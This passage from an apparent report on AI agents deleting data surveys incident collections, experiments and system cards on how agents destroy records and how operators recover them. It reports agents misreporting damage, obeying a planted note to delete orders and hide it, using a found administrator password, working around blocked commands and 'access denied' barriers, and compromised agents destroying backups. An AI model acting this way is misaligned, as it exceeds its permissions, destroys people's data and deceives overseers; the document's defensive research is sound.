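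Publicity may have affected which customers got their data back. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive on a public forum within ten minutes of the deletion, and his post drew wide attention before the company recovered the data. The customer who lost a volume on 13 April asked in a support thread and was told that the deletion was permanent. Railway hasn't said that publicity made any difference, and the two volumes may have differed in ways that affected recovery. But if public complaints do make providers search harder, published cases will overstate a little-known operator's chance of recovery.

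## Incident collections and surveys on how often the loss is permanent

SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS all got their data back, but many people whose agents delete files never recover them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the reports that made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% described damage that was at least partly permanent.

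Collections like this one include many cases that never reach the news and use one set of labels for all cases, but they contain only what somebody chose to report.

### How many losses were permanent

Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, leaving out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, public threads where users report software faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output. They studied consequences in 207 of the reports, which included 158 incidents with confirmed harm and 49 exploits, in which someone had demonstrated a way to attack.

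| Outcome, where known | Share | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 23% | Personal files with no backup |
| Partial loss | 17% | Code that the user had not yet recorded in Git |
| Recoverable with substantial effort | 29% | Files restored from a backup |
| Easy to recover | 31% | Files that a Git command could bring back |

In these examples, the outcome depended on whether a copy already existed. Git can quickly restore a file the programmer has committed, but not the work done since. It is also a weak backup against an agent because it keeps its history in a folder inside the project, which the agent can also delete.

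The 40% figure applies mainly to files on users' own computers, which many people do not back up. It is weak evidence about managed cloud databases, which often come with automatic snapshots. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the harmful operations, and Zhong and colleagues give a leaked credential as an example of irreversible harm. Some of the permanent damage may therefore be something no backup could have repaired.

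In 42% of the reports, the harm reached outside the project the agent was working on, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). One agent corrupted a settings file while installing a tool and then deleted the file, losing the user's server configurations and tokens. Another tried to fix a missing file and removed all the programs the user needed to build software. An operator who relies on the project's Git history or a checkpoint of the project folder would have no copy of these files.

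A second collection, *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), started with 16,586 GitHub issues from 13 projects, including Claude Code. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary work. Of these, 170 (31%) involved data loss. The paper rates 150 incidents as critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm, and another 176 as severe but recoverable.

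The 150 critical incidents include permanent data losses but also wasted money, such as a $2,400 cloud bill for a database that an agent had made far too large. The two collections probably overlap, since both draw on GitHub issues about some of the same products, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two independent samples would be.

### Damage that goes unnoticed

An operator can start a restore only after learning that something is missing, and the agent often doesn't report the loss. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could identify the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it acknowledged the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

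Al Hasan and Biswas found similar behaviour. They labelled as "deception" 86 incidents in which the agent claimed, without evidence, to have done something. They also recorded forged evidence, such as an invented test log, in 53 incidents, and confident assurances about unsafe or unchecked work in 50. They give a total of 189, but one incident can have several labels, so the number of distinct incidents may be lower. The labels describe the agent's output, not its intentions.

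In one case, a developer told an agent to add new code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway. When the developer objected, the agent reported that it had reverted the change, but the change was still there.

Most users notice the damage quickly. Among the incidents where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when the user noticed, 83% were noticed at once, 10% later and 8% never. Those never noticed came from security researchers and typically involved silent theft of credentials. Deleted code can also go unnoticed for a while, especially if deleting it makes an error message disappear.

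Late discovery matters because most backups expire. If the online shop keeps seven nightly backups and an agent deletes half of the product descriptions on a Monday afternoon, the last clean backup is gone by the following Tuesday. The shop would probably discover the loss the next morning if it counted the rows in each table every night, without using the agent, and compared the counts with the previous night's.

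### Data loss in broader catalogues

Two broader catalogues cover agents of all kinds, including those that browse the web or make payments. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a system of agents that finds public incident reports and rebuilds the incidents as tests. It found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Other agents checked each one against its most detailed source, and these checks led to corrections in 76 records and contradicted two. In one of the two, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error.

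After these checks, 199 incidents met the study's criteria, which included that an action chosen by the agent had caused the harm. Of these, 72 caused harm in the real world. Most of the others were attacks that researchers had demonstrated or failures in companies' own tests. Data loss was the most common real-world harm, with 32 incidents, followed by data disclosure and containment breaches, with 10 each. No attacker was involved in 62 of the 72. The most common cause was an action on the wrong target, such as a production database that the agent mistook for a test one.

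Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025, about one a month, to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, nearly eight a month. Incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. The rise in incidents without an attacker may reflect wider use of agents, greater press interest or more openness from AI companies. Of these 90 incidents, 28 caused no real-world harm, and nearly all of those 28 came from companies' evaluations of their own agents, so part of the rise may come from companies publishing more of their test failures.

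The other catalogue is larger but gives less information about data loss. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. A curator labelled the records and a second person reviewed them with the labels visible, so the study has no measure of independent agreement. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells products for securing agents.

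The registry contains 92 safety failures without an attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. Many involve machines such as self-driving vehicles. A generative AI system itself took the harmful action in only 38 of the 92, and 34 of those caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues publish no total for data loss, and they left reversibility out of their analysis because too few sources reported it.

A data loss listed in either catalogue may have been temporary. Both include the Replit deletion, which Kumar and colleagues describe as real data loss even though Replit's rollback restored the database. The 32 incidents in ROGUE-AI therefore show that agents destroy live data in practice, but not how many operators lost data permanently.

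### A survey of reversed agent actions

Surveys can reach companies that never publish their failures. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of security problems caused by rollback, cites a 2026 enterprise survey as evidence that agents are unreliable. It reports that 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% had lost revenue because of agent failures.

The figures come from Kore.ai's *Agent Productivity Index 2026*. Kore.ai sells a platform for building and governing agents, and it commissioned Propeller Insights, a research company, to survey 408 IT and engineering leaders in the United States who already ran agents in production. The report ends by describing how Kore.ai's product addresses the problems the survey found.

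Kore.ai has published two versions of the main result. According to its press release, *New Kore.ai Survey* (2026), 79% of respondents have had to reverse an agent's action. Wu and colleagues word the result the same way, but in the report they cite, 79% is the share of consequential autonomous actions that needed manual reversal. If a company's agents took 1,000 such actions and staff reversed one, the company would count towards the 79% in the press release, but its reversal rate would be 0.1%. The press release version is more plausible, since few companies would keep using agents if they had to undo four in five of the agents' important actions.

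The two documents also differ on the size of the organisations surveyed, which is at least 2,000 employees in the press release and 1,001 to 5,000 in the report. The stated margin of error of 3.0 percentage points is too small for 408 people. The usual formula for a random sample gives 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 408), or about 4.9 points, and a margin of 3.0 would need roughly 1,070 respondents. The report attributes the revenue losses to agent failures in production, but IT Brew's *AI enterprise deployment has governance, security concerns*, based on an interview with Kore.ai's marketing chief, attributes them to security incidents.

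Reversing an action is also much broader than restoring data, and could mean cancelling a payment or changing a decision to approve a customer's request. In the survey, 30% of respondents chose more than four hours as the time for full recovery from an agent failure, which would miss the online shop's target. A third needed four to eight hours just to detect a failure. But the survey gives no estimate of permanent loss. Its published recovery times run from under 30 minutes to three days, and the shares of respondents add up to 100%, which leaves no share for failures from which a company never fully recovered.

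### Why the counts can't be read as rates

People rarely file a report when a restore works. Kumar and colleagues note that "controls that hold are seldom reported", and their sources give no information about how controls performed in 390 of the 487 records. These gaps can greatly distort the share of losses that appear permanent. For example, if agents deleted data 1,000 times and backups restored it in 900 of those cases, 10% of the losses would be permanent. If people then reported 2% of the restored losses and 12% of the permanent ones, there would be 18 reports of restored losses and 12 of permanent ones, so 40% of the reported losses would be permanent.

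- Reports of restored losses: 900 × 0.02 = 18.
- Reports of permanent losses: 100 × 0.12 = 12.
- Share of reports with permanent loss: 12 ÷ 30 = 40%.

Permanent losses would then make up 40% of the public reports, the same share that Zhong and colleagues found, although only 10% of all losses were permanent. The numbers in this example are invented, and public reports could also understate the share of permanent losses if companies hide their worst ones. Al Hasan and Biswas point out that public GitHub issues probably underrepresent incidents at large companies.

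The same problem affects evidence about the recovery features built into agents. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects public reports of people using such features in real work, across 38 harnesses and similar programs. Of 128 reports, 19 described full recovery, 54 partial recovery and 45 failure, while 10 were unclear. Rollback fully recovered the work in only one of 15 reports. One user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work with it. Hapuarachchi warns against reading these results as a failure rate, because 98 of the 128 reports rest only on GitHub issues. The study also counts each kind of feature at most once per program, so a thousand successful rollbacks in one tool would add at most one success to the total.

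Better monitoring can also make the figures look worse. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports a survey of more than 2,500 business leaders by the communications company Sinch. In the survey, 74% had shut down or "rolled back" a customer service agent, which here means withdrawing the agent rather than restoring data. The share was 81% among organisations with fully mature safeguards. Sinch says this is because they detect failures sooner.

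None of these collections compares backups in the same account with independent ones. Zhong and colleagues recorded how hard recovery was, but not where the surviving copy was stored or whether the agent could have deleted it. An incident in which a same-account snapshot restored a table in ten minutes would probably not appear in any of them. Cloud providers could count such restores more easily, because their logs record deletions and restores, and often which identity requested them.

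The collections also lack a figure for how much people use agents, so no one can calculate an hourly rate of permanent loss from them. That rate would be the product of how often an agent meets a hazard, how often it then makes a destructive mistake, and how often no usable backup survives. If an agent met one hazard every 100 hours, made the mistake a quarter of the time and left no usable backup in a tenth of those cases, the rate would be 0.01 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.00025 permanent losses an hour, or one every 4,000 hours.

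ROGUE-AI's tests provide some evidence for the middle number. In recreated incidents that involved no attacker, agents based on five recent models caused the reported harm in 20% to 31% of sessions, compared with at most 1% when Wang and colleagues removed the hazard. In the recreated Replit incident, where running the project's tests wiped a shared production database, the agents destroyed the records in about half of the sessions. These rates apply only when the hazard is present, and an operator can lower the risk by removing it, for example by giving the tests their own database.

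## Experiments on agent mistakes in databases and their recovery

Incident reports rarely mention the times an agent did no harm, but experimenters can count them. Kaya and colleagues ran two experiments on mistakes inside a database. In the first, scripts rather than a language model made the same mistakes on four database engines, so any difference in the outcome came from the engine. In the second, live agents worked on tasks that contained hazards. Neither experiment covers commands to the infrastructure, such as those that deleted a whole server at DataTalks.Club and a disk at PocketOS.

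Both experiments used an invented shop with separate production and staging data. Every fiftieth production record carried a legal-hold mark. The researchers counted a permanent loss if any marked record was still missing, or still changed in a way the task didn't call for, after they had tried the recovery methods available in that setup.

### Scripted mistakes with and without a backup

The scripts drew on a list of 22 mistakes, which included dropping a table, deleting rows in bulk, running a staging clean-up against production and creating a new superuser. They tested PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB with the 21 mistakes that applied to each, and SQLite, which has no user accounts, with 17.

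Without a backup, the mistakes caused permanent loss in 17 cases on PostgreSQL, 18 each on MySQL and MariaDB, and 15 on SQLite. Only one mistake had different results on different engines. In that case, the script opened a transaction (a group of changes that the engine can still cancel), dropped the orders table and then cancelled the transaction. Cancelling restored the table on PostgreSQL and SQLite but had no effect on MySQL and MariaDB, which make pending changes final before dropping a table.

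The researchers then repeated the mistakes with the minimum backup that each vendor's documentation describes. For PostgreSQL, this was a full copy of the server's data and an archive of its change log. For MySQL and MariaDB, it was the change log and a dump, which is a file of commands that recreate the data. For SQLite, it was a copy of the database file. With these backups, no mistake caused permanent loss on any engine, even when the researchers waited ten minutes before restoring.

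Kaya and colleagues describe this result as a check that the vendors' recipes work, not as an estimate of how often a restore succeeds. They made each backup just after loading the data, and nobody made legitimate changes between the backup and the mistake. In a real shop, restoring the SQLite file would lose every order placed since the backup, because there is no log to replay. The scripts also gave the same result every time, so the zeros can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Because the researchers had set up and tested the backups themselves, the experiment excluded the kind of neglect that left GitLab with an empty storage container.

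A superuser account created by mistake on MySQL or MariaDB did survive the restore. These engines keep user accounts in a separate system database, but the dump contained only the shop's databases, so restoring it left the new account in place. PostgreSQL's full copy included the accounts, so restoring it removed the new superuser. The researchers didn't test a MySQL or MariaDB backup that included the system database.

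An operator who restores the orders but doesn't check the list of accounts may therefore leave behind an account that can delete the orders again. This matters most if someone created the account deliberately, for example by taking control of the agent.

### Restricted identities and blocked commands

The scripts also tested two ways of preventing the damage. One was a restricted identity, based on each vendor's least-privilege advice, that could read, add, change and delete rows but not drop tables or alter their structure. The other was a denylist, a filter in front of the database that rejects statements matching dangerous patterns, such as an update with no condition limiting which rows it changes.

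On the three engines with user accounts, 53 combinations of engine and mistake caused permanent loss without protection. The table shows how many of these losses each measure prevented. The denylist result is for the stronger of the two tested.

| Kind of mistake | Cases | Restricted identity | Denylist | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables or other objects | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
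| Deleting rows in bulk | 12 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Overwriting rows in bulk | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Dropping a table with a found credential | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Running a staging clean-up on production | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wiping everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Statements written to get past the denylist | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropping a table in a cancelled transaction | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
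| Total | 53 | 29 | 38 | 41 |

The totals make the denylist look better than it probably is, because the same people wrote the denylist and the mistakes in the same week. A real agent may phrase a destructive statement in a way they didn't think of. The restricted identity also has an advantage in the row for structural changes, because it blocks all of them, including useful ones.

Neither measure stopped the clean-up meant for staging from running on production. It used ordinary delete statements, which the identity needed for its normal work, and nothing in their wording showed that they were meant for another database. Of the tested protections, only a backup covers this mistake.

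### Live agents on nine engines

In the second experiment, the researchers ran six small open models on a laptop for a total of 9,468 trials. Five had between 4 and 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The sixth had 35 billion but used only about 3 billion at a time. The agent could send statements to the database, list its contents and file a final report, but it had no shell. Each task had a limit of 15 turns.

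Most of the tasks sounded routine, such as clearing out staging, freeing disk space or repairing a failing report, and none of the prompts mentioned the hazard. For the main comparison, four of the models each attempted 12 tasks in three wordings, three times per wording, for a total of 432 trials per engine. The researchers ran the full set once with the identity from the vendor's introductory guide, usually a superuser, and once with a restricted identity, except on SQLite, which had only the unrestricted version. No trial had a prepared backup, so the operator could recover only what the engine kept by default.

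| Engine | Trials with loss before recovery | Trials with permanent loss | Permanent loss of original records | The same, restricted identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 62 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ClickHouse | 68 | 17 | 17 | 15 |
| Kafka | 49 | 49 | 14 | 0 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| MySQL | 66 | 66 | 31 | 29 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 47 | 14 | 13 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 59 | 21 | 21 |
| SQLite | 67 | 67 | 27 | Not applicable |
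| Valkey | 57 | 57 | 48 | 0 |

Cassandra had more trials with damage than most of the other engines but no permanent loss, because it takes a snapshot before anyone drops or empties a table. It doesn't take one before an update or a row delete, and an update caused the only permanent loss with a restricted identity, which was on another engine.

ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes, during which UNDROP TABLE can restore it. The researchers ran this command within seconds of the mistake. An operator who noticed after ten minutes would have been too late, so 17 losses is close to the best case. The command also can't recover deleted rows or the contents of an emptied table, and an agent can skip the delay by adding SYNC to its drop statement.

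The agents in this experiment had no shell, but an agent with administrative rights on the server could also delete Cassandra's snapshot files. The other engines offered less protection by default.

| Engine | Can an operator undo a drop or a wipe by default? | What the operator can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | Yes, from the automatic snapshot | A backup that also covers updates and row deletes |
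| ClickHouse | A drop, for 480 seconds | A backup that also covers emptied tables and row deletes |
| PostgreSQL | Only before the transaction is final | A full copy and a log archive, which is off by default |
| SQLite | Only before the transaction is final | A copy of the database file |
| MySQL | Only if the change log goes back far enough | A dump, to use with the log |
| MariaDB | No | A dump and the change log, which is off by default |
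| Valkey | Sometimes, if only one database was emptied and no automatic save has followed | A log of every command, which is off by default |
| OpenSearch | No | A place to store snapshots, since none exists by default |
| MongoDB | No | A dump |
| Kafka | No | An identity that can't delete topics, its named streams of messages |

MySQL's results may be too pessimistic. Its change log is on by default, but the researchers loaded the shop's data with the log off and cleared the log before every trial. On a real server with a complete log, an operator might have recovered some of the data lost in 66 trials.

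Valkey's losses depended partly on how the researchers had arranged the data. Valkey numbers its databases and starts every connection in database 0, which held production. In 23 trials, the agent was supposed to empty staging but didn't switch databases first, so it emptied production. In another 15, it used a command that empties every database, which would have destroyed production under any arrangement.

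### Backups stored beside the data

In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, the shop lost only the backup copy beside its orders table. In 154 of these, the agent was asked to tidy up production. The prompt listed the tables that the application used and told the agent to remove everything else. The backup wasn't on the list, so an agent that deleted it was following its instructions. In the other 61, the agent was asked to free disk space, and the backup was an easy thing to delete.

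Whether this counts as damage depends on the operator's situation. No customer would have noticed, because the original orders were intact. But the shop would have had no copy left if the next mistake had hit the orders themselves. Kaya and colleagues report both measures. When they count only original records, permanent loss without restrictions falls to 177 of 3,887 trials (about 4.6%). They advise operators not to keep a backup in the same part of the database under the identity the agent uses.

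### What least privilege prevented

The restricted identity eliminated the loss of original records on Valkey and Kafka, where nearly all of the loss had come from commands that this identity could not run. It barely reduced the loss of original records on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and OpenSearch, it mainly protected the backup copy, because an agent that can't drop tables can't drop the backup either.

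A large share of the remaining losses came from one task, in which the agent had to summarise recent support notes. The researchers had planted a note instructing automated assistants to delete every cancelled order and not mention it. On the four SQL engines where agents often read the note (ClickHouse, MySQL, PostgreSQL and SQLite), agents that saw it obeyed in 35% to 48% of trials. The restricted identity is allowed to delete rows, so the restriction did not prevent these deletions.

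Agents also found substitutes for blocked commands. In 6 of 36 trials of the disk-space task on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL, the engine blocked the agent from dropping or emptying a table, and the agent then deleted rows from the same table, one statement at a time or in bulk. In 13 trials of a smaller additional experiment, the search engine Elasticsearch blocked agents from using a wildcard to delete several staging indexes (its equivalent of tables). The agents deleted or emptied the same indexes anyway, in 12 of the trials by giving their names. This did no harm because they were supposed to clear staging.

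The restrictions lowered the success rate on ordinary tasks, such as looking up a figure or marking one order as shipped, by at most nine percentage points on any engine. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, the models completed only 8% to 26% of these tasks even without restrictions, so a drop would have been hard to detect. The models were still unsafe on engines they used poorly, because emptying a Valkey database takes only a one-word command, while correcting one order requires some knowledge of how the data is arranged.

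Telling agents not to change anything worked in one case. In 612 trials, the prompt declared a code freeze and asked only for the number of cancelled orders, and no agent wrote to the database. This freeze was easier to obey than the one at SaaStr, because the agents had no unfinished work that might have led them to ignore it.

### The planted administrator credential

The researchers stored a superuser's name and password in one of the shop's tables to test whether a restricted agent would use them. The agent had to remove a staging log that its own identity couldn't delete. No agent saw the password in any of the 288 trials. In 127 of them, the agent guessed at administrator names such as "root", and the database engines rejected every attempt.

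While working on other tasks, agents came across the password in 106 of the 4,032 trials with a restricted identity and used it in 24. In 18 of those 24, the task was to add a column to a table, which the agent's own identity didn't allow, so the agent exceeded its permissions to do what it had been asked to do. Two of the 24 ended in permanent loss, one when the agent dropped a MongoDB database and the other when it deleted the backup copy on OpenSearch.

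The overall rate of 0.6% is low mainly because agents rarely came across the password. They used it in about 23% of the trials where they saw it, but this varied greatly between models. Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of 70 such trials and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34, while the other two main models saw it in only two trials between them and didn't use it.

### Whether the agents' reports were accurate

An operator deciding what to restore might start with the agent's own report. Of the 739 trials with damage, 123 ended without one, nearly always because the agent had run out of turns. An automatic check flagged 49 of the 616 reports from the other trials as wrong or incomplete. The researchers read those 49 and judged 23 to be accurate. In the other 26, about 4% of all the reports, the agent missed, misdescribed or denied the damage. The true number may be higher, because the researchers didn't reread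 the reports that had passed the check.

In at least 20% of damaging trials overall, the operator received no usable account of what had happened. False reports could be more harmful than missing ones, which are at least obvious. Several stated that the agent had emptied the staging database on Valkey when it had emptied production, and an operator who believed this would have no reason to begin a restore. Kaya and colleagues recommend comparing the database with its earlier state rather than relying on the reports.

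### How far the results carry

The rates apply to these small models, this invented shop and tasks that the researchers wrote to contain hazards, so they don't measure how often an agent would cause damage in ordinary work. Permanent loss ranged from 0% to 15.5% across engines and from 3.0% to 16.8% across models, but a statistical comparison of the two ranges didn't establish whether the engine or the model matters more.

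The number of trials also makes the results look more precise than they are. Repeating a task three times gave the same outcome in at least 94% of cases, so the repeats added little information. For MySQL, the range for the true rate of permanent loss is 12% to 19% if all 432 trials are treated as independent, but 7% to 25% after allowing for the similarity between trials. There were only about a dozen distinct tasks, and no difference between restricted and unrestricted identities on a single engine passes a strict test that treats each task as one observation.

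Kaya and colleagues preregistered seven hypotheses. Three met their criteria, two of them largely because of how the experiment was designed. Several of the most useful findings come from analyses they added later, including the separation of original records from the backup copy and the count of agents that used the planted password. The Cassandra result also depends on a later analysis, because the recovery step did nothing in the live trials and the researchers had to replay the agents' statements afterwards to test it. Nearly all the replays reproduced the original damage, and the snapshots are a documented feature, so the finding that Cassandra can undo a drop is more secure than the exact figure of zero.

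The study also doesn't compare a same-account backup with an independent one, because the live trials had no prepared backups and the scripts didn't touch the vendors' backups.

### Destructive actions by frontier models

More capable models might make fewer of these mistakes, but the study, which tested a narrow range of models, found no sign of this. Without restrictions, the rate of permanent loss was 12.0% for the model with 4 billion parameters, 10.8% for one with 9 billion and 12.7% for the one with 35 billion. For the most capable models, the main evidence comes from system cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with a new model. These report how often a model does something destructive, but not whether anyone could restore the data.

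OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the model had to finish a task without overwriting user changes that the testers had deliberately put in its way. Sol, the largest model in the family, avoided overwriting them 83% of the time, compared with 73% for Luna, the smallest, and 88% for the older GPT-5.5. Sol both avoided the overwrite and completed the task correctly in only 44% of cases, the same as GPT-5.5. OpenAI had previously relied on extra cautionary instructions to prevent overwriting, and trained GPT-5.6 to avoid it without them.

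Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that in simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. When the models also had a policy telling them when to ask the user for approval, all four models tested had a rate of 0.0%. These zeros don't rule out failures, since even a model that did nothing destructive in 1,000 independent trials could plausibly have a true rate as high as 0.3%. The tasks also involved applications such as e-mail and project management, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that administers databases.

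Astra was also more likely to respect a barrier such as an "access denied" error. In another test, where respecting the barrier was the correct response, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of trials and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the additional safeguards it uses in its products.

In the test closest to everyday work, OpenAI had both models produce a new final turn for 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company. The results of their commands were simulated, and a monitoring system graded what the models did. It flagged 34 of Astra's turns, about one in 1,600, and 73 of Sol's as serious misbehaviour that a user would strongly object to. This category includes deleting cloud data without approval, disabling monitoring and uploading sensitive files, so the rate of destructive deletions alone must be lower. At Astra's rate,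 a company whose agents performed 10,000 similar tasks a week would see about six serious flags.

One of Astra's flagged turns resembles the substitutions in the database experiment. A user had asked it to add test accounts to a staging workspace, but the normal interface did not allow it. Astra then used an administrative connection to write the accounts directly into the database. The monitor also flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, although it flagged Astra less often overall. Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and this suspicion could have made Astra more careful than it would be in real use. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol in the tasks where neither model showed such signs.

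Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively in pursuit of a user's goals. Analyses of the model's internal activity indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressive while carrying them out.

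## Tests of backups against a compromised agent, and which copy to restore

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* tests the case in which an attacker controls the agent and may use it to destroy the backups too. This is a harder case than the one in Kaya and colleagues' database experiments, where nothing attacked the backups.

The experiments concern the agent's self-state, the stored files that steer its later behaviour. These include its instructions (such as its persona and rules for using tools), its memory of earlier sessions, and its configuration, which can contain a schedule of recurring jobs. An attacker who changes one line of the agent's memory may influence what it does a month later.

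In the study, the attacker can't log in to the machine but can put text in a document or web page that the agent reads. The researchers assume that this text has already compromised the agent, which then does what the attacker wants with all the permissions of its own operating system user.

The agent has to update its memory during ordinary work, so blocking every change to these files isn't practical. In the researchers' tests, three strict controls stopped all six ways of tampering with the main memory file, but they also blocked an update that the operator had approved. Making the file read-only prevented direct edits, but the agent could still delete or replace it. Some harmful changes will therefore get through, and the operator needs a way to undo them.

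### Backups under the agent's own user and under another

To test recovery, the researchers took a snapshot of the agent's files, made one legitimate update, corrupted the files and tried to restore them. They stored the snapshot under either the agent's user account or a separate account whose files the agent couldn't change. In half the tests, the attack also destroyed every backup the agent could reach.

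| Where the backup was | The attack corrupts only the self-state | The attack also destroys the backups it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Under the agent's own user | Restored exactly | No backup left to restore |
| Under a separate user | Restored exactly | Restored exactly |

The researchers then tried eight different attacks on the protected storage. Each time, the restored files matched the originals byte for byte and passed a separate check that they worked.

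The experiment directly supports keeping an independent backup, since the restore failed only when the agent had permission to destroy the copy. But the experiment was small and used one agent program on Linux, so it shows how a restore can fail without giving a failure rate for other systems. The agent also ran as an ordinary user. An agent with administrative rights on the same machine could delete the other user's files too, so its operator would need to keep the backup on a system that none of the agent's identities can administer.

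Every successful restore lost the one legitimate update made after the snapshot, as the researchers had intended. To see how much a rollback might lose in practice, they counted the changes in 236 ordinary sessions. The median session changed one self-state object, which is roughly one file. The average per session ranged from 0.15 for coding tasks to 2.09 for operations work, and 86 sessions changed nothing.

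Multiplying these figures isn't a valid way to estimate the losses from rolling back a month, because the study counts each file only once, even if the agent changes it many times. The figures also cover only the agent's own files. An online shop that rolls back its orders database could lose far more.

### Finding a clean copy

The researchers knew when the corruption had happened, so they knew which snapshot to restore. They leave open how an operator should choose one without that knowledge.

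Suppose the shop makes a backup at the start of each day and keeps it for 7 days. At noon on day 0, an agent corrupts some of the product prices, and nobody notices until noon on day 10. By then the shop has only the copies from days 4 to 10, all of which contain the wrong prices. If it had kept backups for 35 days, 25 of its 35 copies would be clean.

| Copy | Kept under 7-day retention? | Kept under 35-day retention? | Contains the damage? | Work lost by restoring it |
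|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12 hours |
| Day 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.5 days |
| Day 0 | No | Yes | No | 10.5 days |
| Day −24 | No | Yes | No | 34.5 days |

The best clean copy is the one from the start of day 0, twelve hours before the damage. Restoring it loses those twelve hours and the ten days that followed. Noticing the damage sooner would reduce this loss, but keeping backups even longer wouldn't.

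An operator can estimate the retention period as follows:

- Minimum retention = time between backups + time to notice the damage + time to investigate and restore.
- For the shop, with three days to investigate: 1 + 10 + 3 = 14 days.

A retention period that doesn't allow time for the investigation is risky, because old copies keep expiring while the operator looks for the cause. Suspending automatic deletion should therefore be one of the first steps after discovering damage.

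How long damage will go unnoticed is the hardest part to predict. In public incident reports, users spot most damage at once, but a false memory may have no visible effect until a particular task comes up. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a supplier's document on 30 May. An attacker has inserted a payment instruction that is valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the instruction without the end date, and on 13 July it sends a payment to an obsolete account. If that payment is the first sign of trouble, 44 days have passed, and even 35-day retention leaves no clean copy. Also taking a monthly backup and keeping each one for a year would cover such a delay, but the latest clean copy might then be up to a month older than the damage.

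The operator then has to find the first damaged copy. If the damage persists from one copy to the next, the operator can restore the middle copy in an isolated environment, check it, and repeat the search in the earlier half if it is damaged or the later half if it is clean. This takes at most six test restores for 35 copies. It works only if the operator knows what damage to look for, and a wrong price is easier to spot than a plausible sentence in an agent's memory.

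Security alerts are an unreliable guide to when the damage began. In the self-state tests, a standard tool for detecting changed files raised an alarm in 52 of 55 attacks, but also in all 32 ordinary sessions that had changed self-state. An operator who treated the earliest alarm as the start of the damage might restore a copy that is much too old and lose good work. The two most selective detectors raised false alarms in only 3 of 60 ordinary sessions, but they could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks.

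### Restoring only the damaged part

Selective restoration removes the harmful changes and keeps the legitimate ones. *Ancora* (2025) describes a system that does this for web applications in four steps:

1. Find the earliest harmful operation and choose the latest clean snapshot from before it.
2. Return the whole database to that snapshot.
3. Collect every database operation since then from the application's logs, and remove the harmful ones.
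4. Run the remaining operations again in their original order.

For the shop, this means loading the copy from day 0 and replaying ten and a half days of orders without the agent's price changes. An ordinary point-in-time restore could return the database to one second before the damage, but the shop would lose the ten days of orders after it.

Selective restoration depends on a complete and trustworthy log. If entries are missing, the replay will leave out some of the orders. If the agent can edit the log, an attacker can disguise the harmful operations as ordinary ones, and the replay will bring the damage back. Munirathinam (2026) acknowledges such a weakness in *memorywire*, a system for storing agents' memories. Its code only ever adds entries to the audit log, but anyone who can write to the database file can delete them. Munirathinam proposes cryptographically linking each entry to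 the one before, so that tampering is visible, and regularly exporting the log to locked storage. An operator who plans to restore selectively should protect the log as carefully as the backup.

The log also has to show which changes the agent made. If the agent uses the operator's login, its changes and the operator's appear under one name and are hard to separate. Giving the agent its own identity therefore helps with recovery, even if that identity has the same rights.

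Knowing who made a change doesn't establish whether it was harmful. The self-state study compared 21 attacks with 21 matching clean runs. In all 42 runs, the records identified the changed file and showed that the agent had changed it. The records looked much the same for attacks and clean runs, so a person or another system would have to judge the content.

Some legitimate operations also depend on harmful ones. Suppose the agent cut the price of a bicycle from $500 to $50 and a customer then bought one. If the operator removes the price change and replays the purchase, the order might show either price, depending on how the application recorded the purchase. The operator then has to decide which price is right. Deciding this for a few hundred orders could take longer than the restore.

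#### Repairing an agent's memory

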